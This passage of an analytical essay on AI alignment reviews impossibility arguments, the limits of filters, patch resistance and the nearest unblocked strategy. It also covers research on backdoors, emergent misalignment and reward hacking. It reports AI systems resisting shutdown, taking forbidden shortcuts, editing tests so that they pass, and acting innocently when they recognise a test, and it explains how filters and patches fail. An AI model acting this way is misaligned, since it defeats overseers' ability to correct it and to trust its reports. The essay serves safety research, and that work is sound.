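Even a proof of safety might not be enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, warn that the mathematical definition of safety may leave out some catastrophes. A provably safe system may also perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it.

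### Why good behaviour can't prove alignment

If developers can't read a model's goals from its weights, they have to infer them from its behaviour. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that this can't work. He calls alignment an infeasible goal, basically because a large model can behave in so many ways, in so many circumstances, that any test covers only a tiny part of them.

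His argument draws on the old philosophical puzzle that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules. Suppose the file-deleting agent, after correction, asks permission before each of its next 1,000 deletions. It may have learned to ask always, to ask until the end of the year, or to ask unless the disk is full. Another 1,000 such deletions would rule out some rules but leave infinitely many others. On this view, developers can't know that a model has learned the goal they intended until it is too late to matter.

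This is correct as a claim about certainty, but it applies to everything people learn from experience. A bridge that has carried traffic for 50 years might be made of steel that will fail on a particular date. Engineers ignore this possibility because nothing they know about steel gives them reason to take it seriously. They need to show that the dangerous possibilities are very unlikely, without having to rule out every conceivable one.

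Arvan's argument is more worrying for AI than for bridges because some of the dangerous rules that would fit a model's test results are plausible. A capable model, unlike steel, may notice that it is being tested and may have learned to behave well only then. More tests of the same kind can't rule this out.

### What a filter outside the model can miss

A developer who can't verify a model may try to use a separate filter to check the requests it receives and the answers it gives. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful requests from harmless ones.

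The proof assumes that some cryptographic problems can't be solved without a minimum amount of computing. It also assumes that the filter's designers can query the model but not inspect its weights, and that the filter has to let nearly all harmless requests through. The limit on the filter's computing power is realistic. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), filters have to decide quickly after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the developer would have to make the filter safe too.

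Ball and colleagues also have a result about filters that check the model's answers. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but to get it they had to construct both a suitable model and a suitable definition of harm.

The researchers admit that the models in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that weaknesses which first seemed artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how often current filters will fail. The theorem also doesn't apply to measures that don't judge text, such as read-only access.

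### From imperfect to insufficient

None of these results shows that partial control is insufficient. Yampolskiy needs his second step to reach that conclusion, and his own evidence makes the step look doubtful. He quotes an engineer's remark that no one has ever shown anything made by humans to be incapable of failing. The same is true of aircraft and bridges, yet people reasonably use them because the chance of disaster is low enough. Dung and Mai also start from the premise that no single technique guarantees safety, and they cite Arvan's argument in support. They conclude that developers should combine techniques with different weaknesses.

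The infinite number of possible failures doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a system can fail in infinitely many ways over a year. The likeliest failure has a probability of one in 1,000, and each of the others is half as likely as the one before. The chance of any failure at all is then no more than

1/1000 + 1/2000 + 1/4000 + 1/8000 + … = 1/500.

If the developer patches the ten likeliest failures, infinitely many remain, but their total probability is only about one in 512,000.

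The result is different if the probabilities shrink more slowly. In the series 1/1000 + 1/2000 + 1/3000 + 1/4000 + …, the first 12,367 terms add up to 1/100, and the total keeps growing without limit. If each term is the probability of a separate, independent failure, at least one failure is certain to happen, even if the first million are patched. Yampolskiy's argument would work if the failure probabilities of a highly capable system followed a series like this one, but he doesn't show that they do.

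His claim that patches create new weaknesses has the same gap. If each patch removes a failure and adds new ones that are together a tenth as likely, patching still makes the system safer. It stops helping when the new failures are together as likely as the old one. Developers can measure these likelihoods for common failures but hardly at all for very rare ones.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

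A defender of Yampolskiy can reply that these sums use invented numbers. Nobody can assign a probability to a failure nobody has thought of, so the correct series is unknown.

This is a strong reply, but developers don't always need a separate probability for each failure, because trial runs measure the total failure rate directly. Statisticians can also estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear, using a method that Turing devised with his colleague I. J. Good. If 12 kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once in 100,000 tasks, the chance that the next task will fail in a new way is about 12 in 100,000. Like any result from trials, this estimate assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, and it is little use for very rare catastrophes. It also doesn't show how bad a new failure would be.

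A deeper problem is that a capable system doesn't pick its actions at random. Yampolskiy's 2019 paper opens with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence is unlike the noise of a random number generator. A person making random chess moves would almost never find a given ten-move combination, but a strong player may find it whenever the combination wins the game.

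In the halving series, the 31st failure has about one chance in a trillion. That chance is negligible if the system could only reach the failure by accident, but if the failure is the easiest remaining way to finish a task, a system that searches well might find it on the first day. Patching the more obvious routes can then push the system towards it. The probabilities measured before the patches no longer apply, and the risk depends on whether a harmful route exists, whether the system can find it, and whether taking it would serve the system's goal.

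This weakens the case for patches much more than the case for controls on effects, such as read-only access, which leave no other routes for the system to find. But such a control still fails if the system finds a flaw in it, so the developer has to search for flaws at least as well as the system can. That gets harder as the system becomes more capable, and may eventually be impossible.

### What the argument establishes

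The impossibility results make an absolute guarantee unrealistic for a general system whose workings nobody understands, and they show that a finite list of patches can't cover every failure. But they don't show that the remaining risk must be large. No result described here meets the standard for a real impossibility proof set by Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes on this point. Such a proof would have to show that nobody can build a self-improving system with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability", meaning a total chance of failure that stays small through many rounds of self-improvement.

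Yampolskiy's insistence that only complete safety is enough is also hard to reconcile with his advice. He ends the 2020 paper by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, but those efforts would be pointless if partial safety were worthless. The measures he discusses elsewhere are partial controls. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* reports that he has explored monitoring a system from its creation and using separate AI systems to control what goes in and out. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, he asks for AI that people can limit, understand and undo.

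His argument is stronger when he says that developers of superintelligence should have to prove that it is controllable. A system isn't safe just because no one has proved that controlling it is impossible. If a system might deliberately look for a way around its controls and cause permanent harm, then before relying on those controls, its developer needs evidence that the system can't find a way around them or wouldn't use one.

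## Why blocking one behaviour can bring out a similar one

If someone blocks the best way a system has found to reach a goal, the system's search moves on to the next best, which is often much like the first. Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes only make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still have a solution, but the obvious fixes will probably disappoint. The entry traces most alleged cases to subgoals that help with almost any goal and to human values too complicated for a short rule.

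### The shutdown button

Staying switched on is the standard example of a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, since a system can't do anything more towards its goal while it is off. A patch that blocks one way of staying active leaves this reason in place, so the system may find another way. Suppose programmers add a shutdown function to a system that can modify its own code. The system deletes the function because it will achieve more if it keeps running. The programmers then subtract a million points from its score if it deletes or disables the function, so it leaves the function alone and writes another that restarts the system after each shutdown. When they apply the same penalty to running after a shutdown, it builds a separate program that carries on its work while it is officially off.

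The example assumes that the system's goals favour carrying on even when people want it to stop. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this assumption needs more support than it usually gets. A system may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm, and a system whose goals include avoiding harm would take that into account.

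Experiments on shutdown give only limited support to the idea that blocking one behaviour brings out a similar one. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept themselves running 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% with a clearer instruction, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. So the patches mostly worked, and unclear instructions probably caused much of the resistance. But the models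 had little to gain by staying on, and none of these experiments tested a system that could write itself a restart function.

A more thorough remedy would remove the AI's reason to stay on. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents, which collect coins on a small grid, to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this indifference makes agents collect less. If pressing a button extends the game from two moves to five, an ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while an indifferent agent takes the short game about half the time. The loss grows without limit as designers add more coins to the longer game.

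### Values too complicated for a short rule

The second source of patch resistance is that each new definition of the goal is still far simpler than what the programmers mean by a good life, so its highest-scoring outcome is something they'd hate. This doesn't involve self-preservation. Suppose programmers want an AI system to do good, and they tell it to make people smile because smiling usually goes with happiness. The system proposes holding people's lips up with metal pins. When the programmers change the goal to the brain states behind smiling, it proposes giving people heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the brain produce its own opiates. When they explain that the happiness should come from natural events, it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world.

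Arbital compares this to an episode in early AI research. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but not during an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Researchers who used formal logic had to keep adding special rules for cases like this. Causal models, which represent what causes what, later handled all of them compactly. The comparison gives some grounds for hope, because researchers no longer needed the special rules once they found a better representation. People disagree about whether human values have a similarly compact representation, and Arbital's entry assumes they don't.

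### The argument in steps

The nearest unblocked strategy is the option most like a forbidden one that the prohibition doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out why a system might keep arriving at it. At stage *i*, the system has a set of options and a score *U*ᵢ for each, and it picks the highest-scoring option, *X*ᵢ. People find *X*ᵢ harmful and add a penalty *P*ᵢ, which is large for the options they have listed and zero for all others. The new score is

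*U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ,

and the system picks the best option that the penalty missed.

The agent in the shared folder, with its full disk and stalled program, might face these options:

| Plan | Score | When the agent can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete the measurement files | 10 | From the start |
| A′: remove most of the readings from the files | 9.8 | From the start |
| B: ask the owner what it may delete | 6 | From the start |
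| A″: move the files to a temporary folder that empties overnight | 9.9 | After an upgrade |

At first the agent picks A. A penalty of 100 lowers the value of A to −90, so the agent picks A′ and the data are still lost. After a second penalty, on A′, it picks B and asks before touching anything. The developer could reasonably think the problem is solved. Then an upgrade makes A″ possible. A″ has no penalty, so the agent picks it and the data are lost again.

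A′ and A″ are near-copies of A, and they score nearly as well because they also free the disk at once without waiting for anyone, which is what made A attractive to the agent.

The list fails if even one harmful plan is available, unlisted and scores higher than every harmless one. Suppose each new option that an upgrade brings has a 1 in 1,000 chance, independent of the others, of being harmful, unlisted and scoring more than 6. With 100 new options, the chance of at least one such plan is about 10%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. The agent will pick such a plan unless a harmless one scores higher. People who make this argument usually give that exception too little weight. If the upgraded agent can also compress the files without losing any readings, and that scores 10.5, the upgrade has made it safer.

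Arbital gives the example of a system told to make people happy. The programmers ban it from giving people heroin, then a list of other drugs, and then from forcibly drugging anyone itself. It turns to outside machines, paid helpers and finally an advertising campaign to get people to take drugs. They ban that too, and all seems well for a while. By the time the system thinks of altering people's brains to produce opiates, it is capable enough to stop anyone from editing it. Arbital acknowledges that the story could end well if the system kept checking new plans with its users and letting them correct it, but advises against relying on that.

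A milder version happened in a naval wargame, where the computer scientist Douglas Lenat designed his fleet with help from his program Eurisko. The rules required part of the fleet to stay behind as fuel tenders, and Eurisko suggested using warships, which could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that swapping took time. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet, which was another way to get rid of a damaged ship.

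### Whether current systems search for the highest score

Arbital's entry lists three preconditions for the argument, one of which is that the system searches for whatever meets some criterion. A program that only imitates what people do, without comparing outcomes, has no second-best plan to turn to.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models start out closer to imitators, that they aren't optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that making them act like optimisers takes work. The researchers had models from 2025 repeat the same tasks many times and divided the error into bias, a consistent lean towards one wrong result, and variance, the scatter between attempts. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. A system that fails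 in a different way each time isn't searching for the nearest unblocked strategy, so patches against its most common failures should hold up fairly well.

Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined correct answers, though. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Developers often patch a model because training has rewarded the wrong thing, so the reassuring result may not hold in those cases.

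Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it would be a likely place for the search to appear. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training on problems with checkable answers. At each stage, the model answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged the answers. The share of answers showing this kind of reasoning was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end, so more optimisation didn't steadily produce more of it. The evidence is weak because the prompts tested what the model wrote, not what it did, and at the 46% peak a second judge agreed with the first only 55% of the time.

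Tests of agents are more informative. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, such as covering a cloud budget shortfall. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which policy forbade in most versions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%. When the official procedure worked and policy forbade the shortcut, they took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the experimenters made the official procedure impossible to complete, this rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

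This experiment tests whether an agent that loses one route looks for another that meets the same criterion, and some agents did. It isn't quite a test of the nearest unblocked strategy, because the experimenters blocked the good route rather than the bad one. In the runs where a review of the logs confirmed a shortcut, the agent had usually tried the official route first. In versions that permitted the shortcut, agents took it less often when it didn't help with the task. The models differed greatly. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. When they were 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

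The precondition therefore holds for some current agents some of the time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users' intentions, but the argument requires only that an agent keep trying things until the task is done.

### Whether anyone could list the near-copies

The argument also requires a domain with too many near-copies of the blocked behaviour for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre works because a person can check that no other square has the same effect. Arbital argues that a ban on heroin, by contrast, will very likely leave some other chemical or trick with much the same effect. Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses move to one that barely complies.

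The developer of an agent built on a language model partly decides how many options it has. A customer service agent that can look up an order, refund it or pass it to a person has few options, and someone could check most of them. An agent that can write and run programs has more options than anyone could list, which is also why it is useful.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues stress that designers can usually patch any single failure like this once they have identified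 it, but there are too many to identify in advance.

That is right about ways of causing harm, but read-only access would protect the thresholds and the simulator, as it does the shared folder. The designers would only have to know that both need protecting.

### Whether designers can state what they want

The remaining precondition is that the designers can't specify exactly what they value. A chess program may search for strange moves, but its designers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need a growing list of bad ways to win. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that real goals can never be defined this exactly, because nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

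Marklund and colleagues try to measure how much a designer would have to specify. They consider a very capable agent that chooses its actions to score well on a fixed objective, where the objective judges only outcomes. To be safe, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer really wants:

(1/*p*) × *D*(*v*, *e*).

Here *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The lowest acceptable value of the result is *v*, on a scale where 1 is the best possible, and *e* is roughly the value to expect if the agent optimised an arbitrary objective. *D* is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, and it grows as *e* shrinks. The term 1/*p* appears because most particular outcomes will be unreachable, so the designer has to supply a long list of acceptable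 alternatives.

If *v* is 0.5, *e* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive because they expect one safe outcome to require terabytes, and they multiply that by millions or billions of outcomes. So the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe objective is infeasible. That depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which nobody has measured. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them.

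Trained language models generalise beyond the specific cases they were trained on. Thorstad gives the example of someone who finds a stranger's albino snake unattended and knows not to steal it, despite never having been in that situation. He thinks a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one either. Models have also learned much of what "harmful" means from billions of pages of human writing, rather than from a definition written by developers. This seems to me the weakest point of the original argument when applied to current systems.

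The model won't necessarily act on what it has learned. In the office tasks, the log review confirmed 83 shortcuts, and in 69 of them the agent had opened the policy or another document marking the boundary before crossing it. The agent may not have understood what it opened, but ignorance is not the most likely explanation for all 69.

### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, mostly agreed with the argument in a comment on Arbital's entry. He thought a system that maximises some simple stand-in for human values, minus a list of exceptions, looked "totally doomed", so he doubted that anyone sensible would build one. But he saw nearest unblocked strategies as an objection to one approach to alignment, rather than a difficulty that every approach has to overcome.

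Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty would come back in other designs. He suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced systems will choose actions by their consequences, or maximise anything at all over a rich set of options. Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents, which take the actions they expect an overseer to approve of. Yudkowsky bet that these would turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details. He also said he would edit the entry to make clear that the problem depends on systems choosing or maximising in this way.

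Developers have since taken an approach that neither of them quite described. They train models to score well on imperfect measures, rather than giving a chatbot an explicit formula for human happiness. When they find a fault, they add examples or penalties against it, which looks a good deal like a stand-in with exceptions. However, the score shapes the model only during training. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but they leave open whether a finished model, whose weights no longer change, behaves as if it were still maximising one. Christiano's reply is convincing to the extent that finished models don't behave this way.

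### Learning from the pattern of patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed using patches as evidence of broader restrictions. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owners add a new ban each time. Armstrong suggested that the robot should work out what these bans have in common and stop breaking vases of any colour. More ambitiously, he hoped a system could infer restrictions nobody had mentioned from patches about quite different things.

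Ordinary training on examples works somewhat like this, since a model that has learned to refuse 1,000 harmful requests will usually refuse others like them. For the folder agent, penalties on A and A′ might teach it not to destroy other people's data, which would rule out A″ before the agent could do it. But the same penalties could also teach it only not to alter measurement files, which would still let it move them to another folder, or not to destroy data when someone will notice. Armstrong saw this danger and asked whether a system could learn the intended rule without just learning to manipulate the people who issue the patches. Only experiments on corrected models can show which lesson a model has learned.

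### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Arbital's entry recommends allowing the system to do only what people have approved, rather than everything they haven't forbidden. If the folder agent may only ask the owner and clear its own temporary files, then A, A′ and A″ are all ruled out, even after the upgrade. If people fail to approve an action, the usual result is an unfinished job rather than the harm that can come from failing to forbid one.

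Limiting an agent to a list of permitted methods can leave many jobs unfinished. In the office tasks, models finished 99% of runs when the official procedure worked. When it didn't, they finished only 12%, all by other means. The experimenters designed the procedure to fail in those runs, so the result doesn't measure how often real procedures fail, but it does show how much an agent may leave undone when no permitted method works. A company that sees its agents stuck like this will be tempted to permit more methods.

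Some entries on a list of permitted actions allow the very behaviour the list was meant to prevent. An agent that may run any program can do whatever a program can do, and one that may edit a file can also empty it. The entries have to be narrow, so the list suits a refund agent much better than a research assistant that is useful because it tries things nobody has thought of.

One simple measure is to give models a way to report that they are stuck. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the obstacle. A reminder of the policy worked equally well, so the benefit may have come partly from drawing attention to the rule. Most of the remaining shortcuts were in the budget task, where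 the models could still use the tool for moving another team's credits. Removing that tool would have been a more reliable fix.

### When capability grows

Arbital's most worrying prediction is that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably "break hard" at a much higher one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found something like this in four simulated environments whose rewards were slightly wrong. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse at the real task. In some cases, their behaviour shifted sharply once they passed a capability threshold.

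A small calculation shows how a smooth increase can produce an abrupt change. Marklund and colleagues describe a system that seeks a high score *U* while staying close to some harmless base behaviour, as developers often require of language models during reinforcement learning. Such a system chooses each option with a probability proportional to

(base probability) × *e*^(λ*U*),

where λ is the strength of the push towards high scores. Let the base behaviour choose plan B, worth 6, in 99.9% of cases and the harmful A′, worth 9.8, in the other 0.1%. When λ is 0.1, the system chooses A′ about 0.15% of the time. When λ is 1, it does so about 4% of the time, and when λ is 3, about 99%. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some sufficiently gentle push makes a system useful even with a crude objective. The difficulty is that developers keep pushing harder, because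 stronger systems are worth more.

The same numbers support the reply that gradual progress gives warning, a view associated with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. A developer who raises λ in small steps will see the failure rate climb from 0.15% to 4% long before it reaches 99%, and can stop, restore the data and change the objective. A developer who raises λ from 0.1 to 3 in one step gets no such warning. Marklund and colleagues think repeatedly updating the objective should help, though their theorem doesn't cover it.

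Small steps are not enough if the early failures are irreversible or if nobody recognises them as failures. Patching can itself hide failures. If the developer responds to the 4% only by penalising A′, the measured failure rate drops to zero, but the push towards high scores stays as strong as before. The next warning then comes only when the agent becomes able to carry out A″.

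## How far trained-in corrections reach

Researchers can estimate how far a correction reaches by training a model against some examples of a fault and then testing it on cases unlike those examples. The developer of the agent in the shared folder might train it to ask before deleting files, then see whether it also asks before ending a colleague's program, or still asks when it is forty hours into a task. If it does, the correction reaches well past the training examples. These tests are an imperfect substitute for cases nobody has foreseen, because somebody had to think of the test cases too.

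### A planted fault that survived

In the best-known early experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. This is called a backdoor. They then tried to correct the models with examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, with reinforcement learning based on human ratings, and with adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and training against them. According to Dung and Mai, even all three methods together could fail to remove the backdoor.

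Hubinger and colleagues deliberately put the backdoors in their models, so their experiment shows that safety training can miss such a fault, but not how often ordinary models contain one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) add in *Conditional misalignment* that the backdoors persisted under some conditions, which does not mean that nothing removes them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

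A year later, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent misalignment* (2025) a broad fault that they had not deliberately trained into a model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, or at odds with what its developers would want. The figure rose to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks. Researchers now call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment.

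Two comparison models help explain it. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that when the user asks for insecure code, the examples no longer imply that the assistant means harm. So a model may learn something about what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, as well as how to do the task. Corrections that imply a conscientious assistant could then improve its behavior on other tasks, while training that rewards small dishonesties could make it worse.

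Later work has made the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions afterwards because they had given interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, twice each, and had them complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models were consistently more misaligned after the insecure code, and three more showed the effect in one of their two runs.

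Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of training too long. This is encouraging for developers who know which training data to worry about. But the two consistently affected models were among the largest, each with over 200 billion weights, so the problem may be more common in highly capable systems. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) is less hopeful about training schedules. It varied the schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. Both results could be right, since stopping early means accepting a slightly worse fit.

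Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can also misbehave in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same subject area as the training data, and they compared most of the models with copies trained on the same prompts but with good answers. A developer who halves the overall rate may still have left one kind of misbehaviour untouched.

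Removing bad examples from the training data doesn't always remove the fault either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a model trained on agent transcripts written by other models under harmless instructions. In tests, the trained model leaked information in 11.0% of cases when Claude had written the transcripts and 15.5% when Gemini had, compared with 4.6% without this training. Nobody would have predicted this side effect from the instructions, though it was limited to some behaviours, as blackmail stayed near zero.

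### Corrections that reach only part of the fault

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported misalignment that arose in something close to ordinary training. They let models learn reward hacking, which means cheating on training tasks, for example by passing an automated check without doing the work. The models then became more broadly misaligned, as Betley's had. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, the models no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests. They still showed it when working as agents, and up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some of those tests.

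Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating is allowed on this task, and leave it out afterwards. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission has less reason to learn that it is a bad assistant. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The models still cheated on the training tasks, so the remedy limits the damage from cheating that the developer has failed to prevent.

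Dubiński and colleagues tested whether remedies like these remove misalignment or confine it to certain situations. They gave models several kinds of flawed training, applied a remedy, and asked them the usual questions with and without a cue from the flawed training. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was often just an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions | With a cue |
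|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the insecure code with four times as many harmless chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Have the user request the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

The last remedy is Betley's comparison model, which had looked safe. With GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.1, it still looked mostly safe, and 0.3% of its answers were misaligned under the same cue.

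The cues didn't have to involve code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and the misalignment extended well beyond harmful recipes.

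The remedies still have some use. Later training on harmless chats did very well, with the 0.41% rate of misaligned answers in the table comparing with 25% under the same cue for a model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code. But 0.41% is still 410 bad answers in every 100,000, and a developer could easily miss them. If a developer asked eight questions 100 times each and got 800 clean answers, the 3/*n* rule would only put the rate below about 0.4%, and only for those eight questions asked in that way.

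Inoculated models can still show the unwanted behavior when an instruction mentions it, even if the instruction forbids it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that had made earlier models claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name, but they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without any instruction at test time, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction restored, the models did so in nearly all answers. They also did so in a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters, although results varied a lot from one trained model to another. A developer could plausibly add that last instruction as a further safety measure.

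Anthropic's own use of inoculation is probably less exposed to this, because its models learn from their own attempts and reason before answering. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions and found that each helped. In a test that trained models to answer trivia questions wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Including reasoning in the training examples cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, Dubiński and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their reduction of 75% to 90% without the training instruction present, so that figure doesn't show how their models behave when something resembles the instruction.

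### Removing a tendency or teaching when to hide it

Correction may stop the folder agent from treating other people's data as an obstacle, which would remove the tendency behind the deletion, or it may only teach the agent to ask first in situations like the training examples. The agent would score the same on familiar tests either way, but in the second case it would still have the tendency and would act on it in other situations.

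Concealment in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive. Dubiński and colleagues think that flawed training both shifts a model's general tendencies and ties some behaviour to particular features of the prompt, such as code templates. Remedies reduce the general shift but may leave the tied behaviour in place. In a highly capable system, that behaviour could be tied to any sign that nobody is checking.

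In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models against covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. Covert actions became rarer but didn't stop. MIRI reports that the study also found that models could recognise a test and act innocently to pass it when they would otherwise have failed. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models spotting the tests, but the falling rate of covert actions in tests can't show how much.

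Several kinds of test could help show whether a correction removed a tendency or only hid it. In the simplest, which Dubiński and colleagues used, testers ask a model the same question with and without features of the flawed training. If the answers differ, the tendency has survived, but matching answers may just mean that the testers picked the wrong features. Testers who don't know which training examples were bad are unlikely to guess the right features, and trying every possible one isn't practical.

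Testers can also use hostile prompts to look for misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two models on insecure code but stopped before either showed misalignment on the same ordinary tests. They then gave both models hostile prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as a copy trained on secure code, so stopping early seems to have prevented the misalignment. Qwen3-235B behaved like a copy that had completed the insecure training, so it was probably already misaligned in a way the ordinary tests had not detected.

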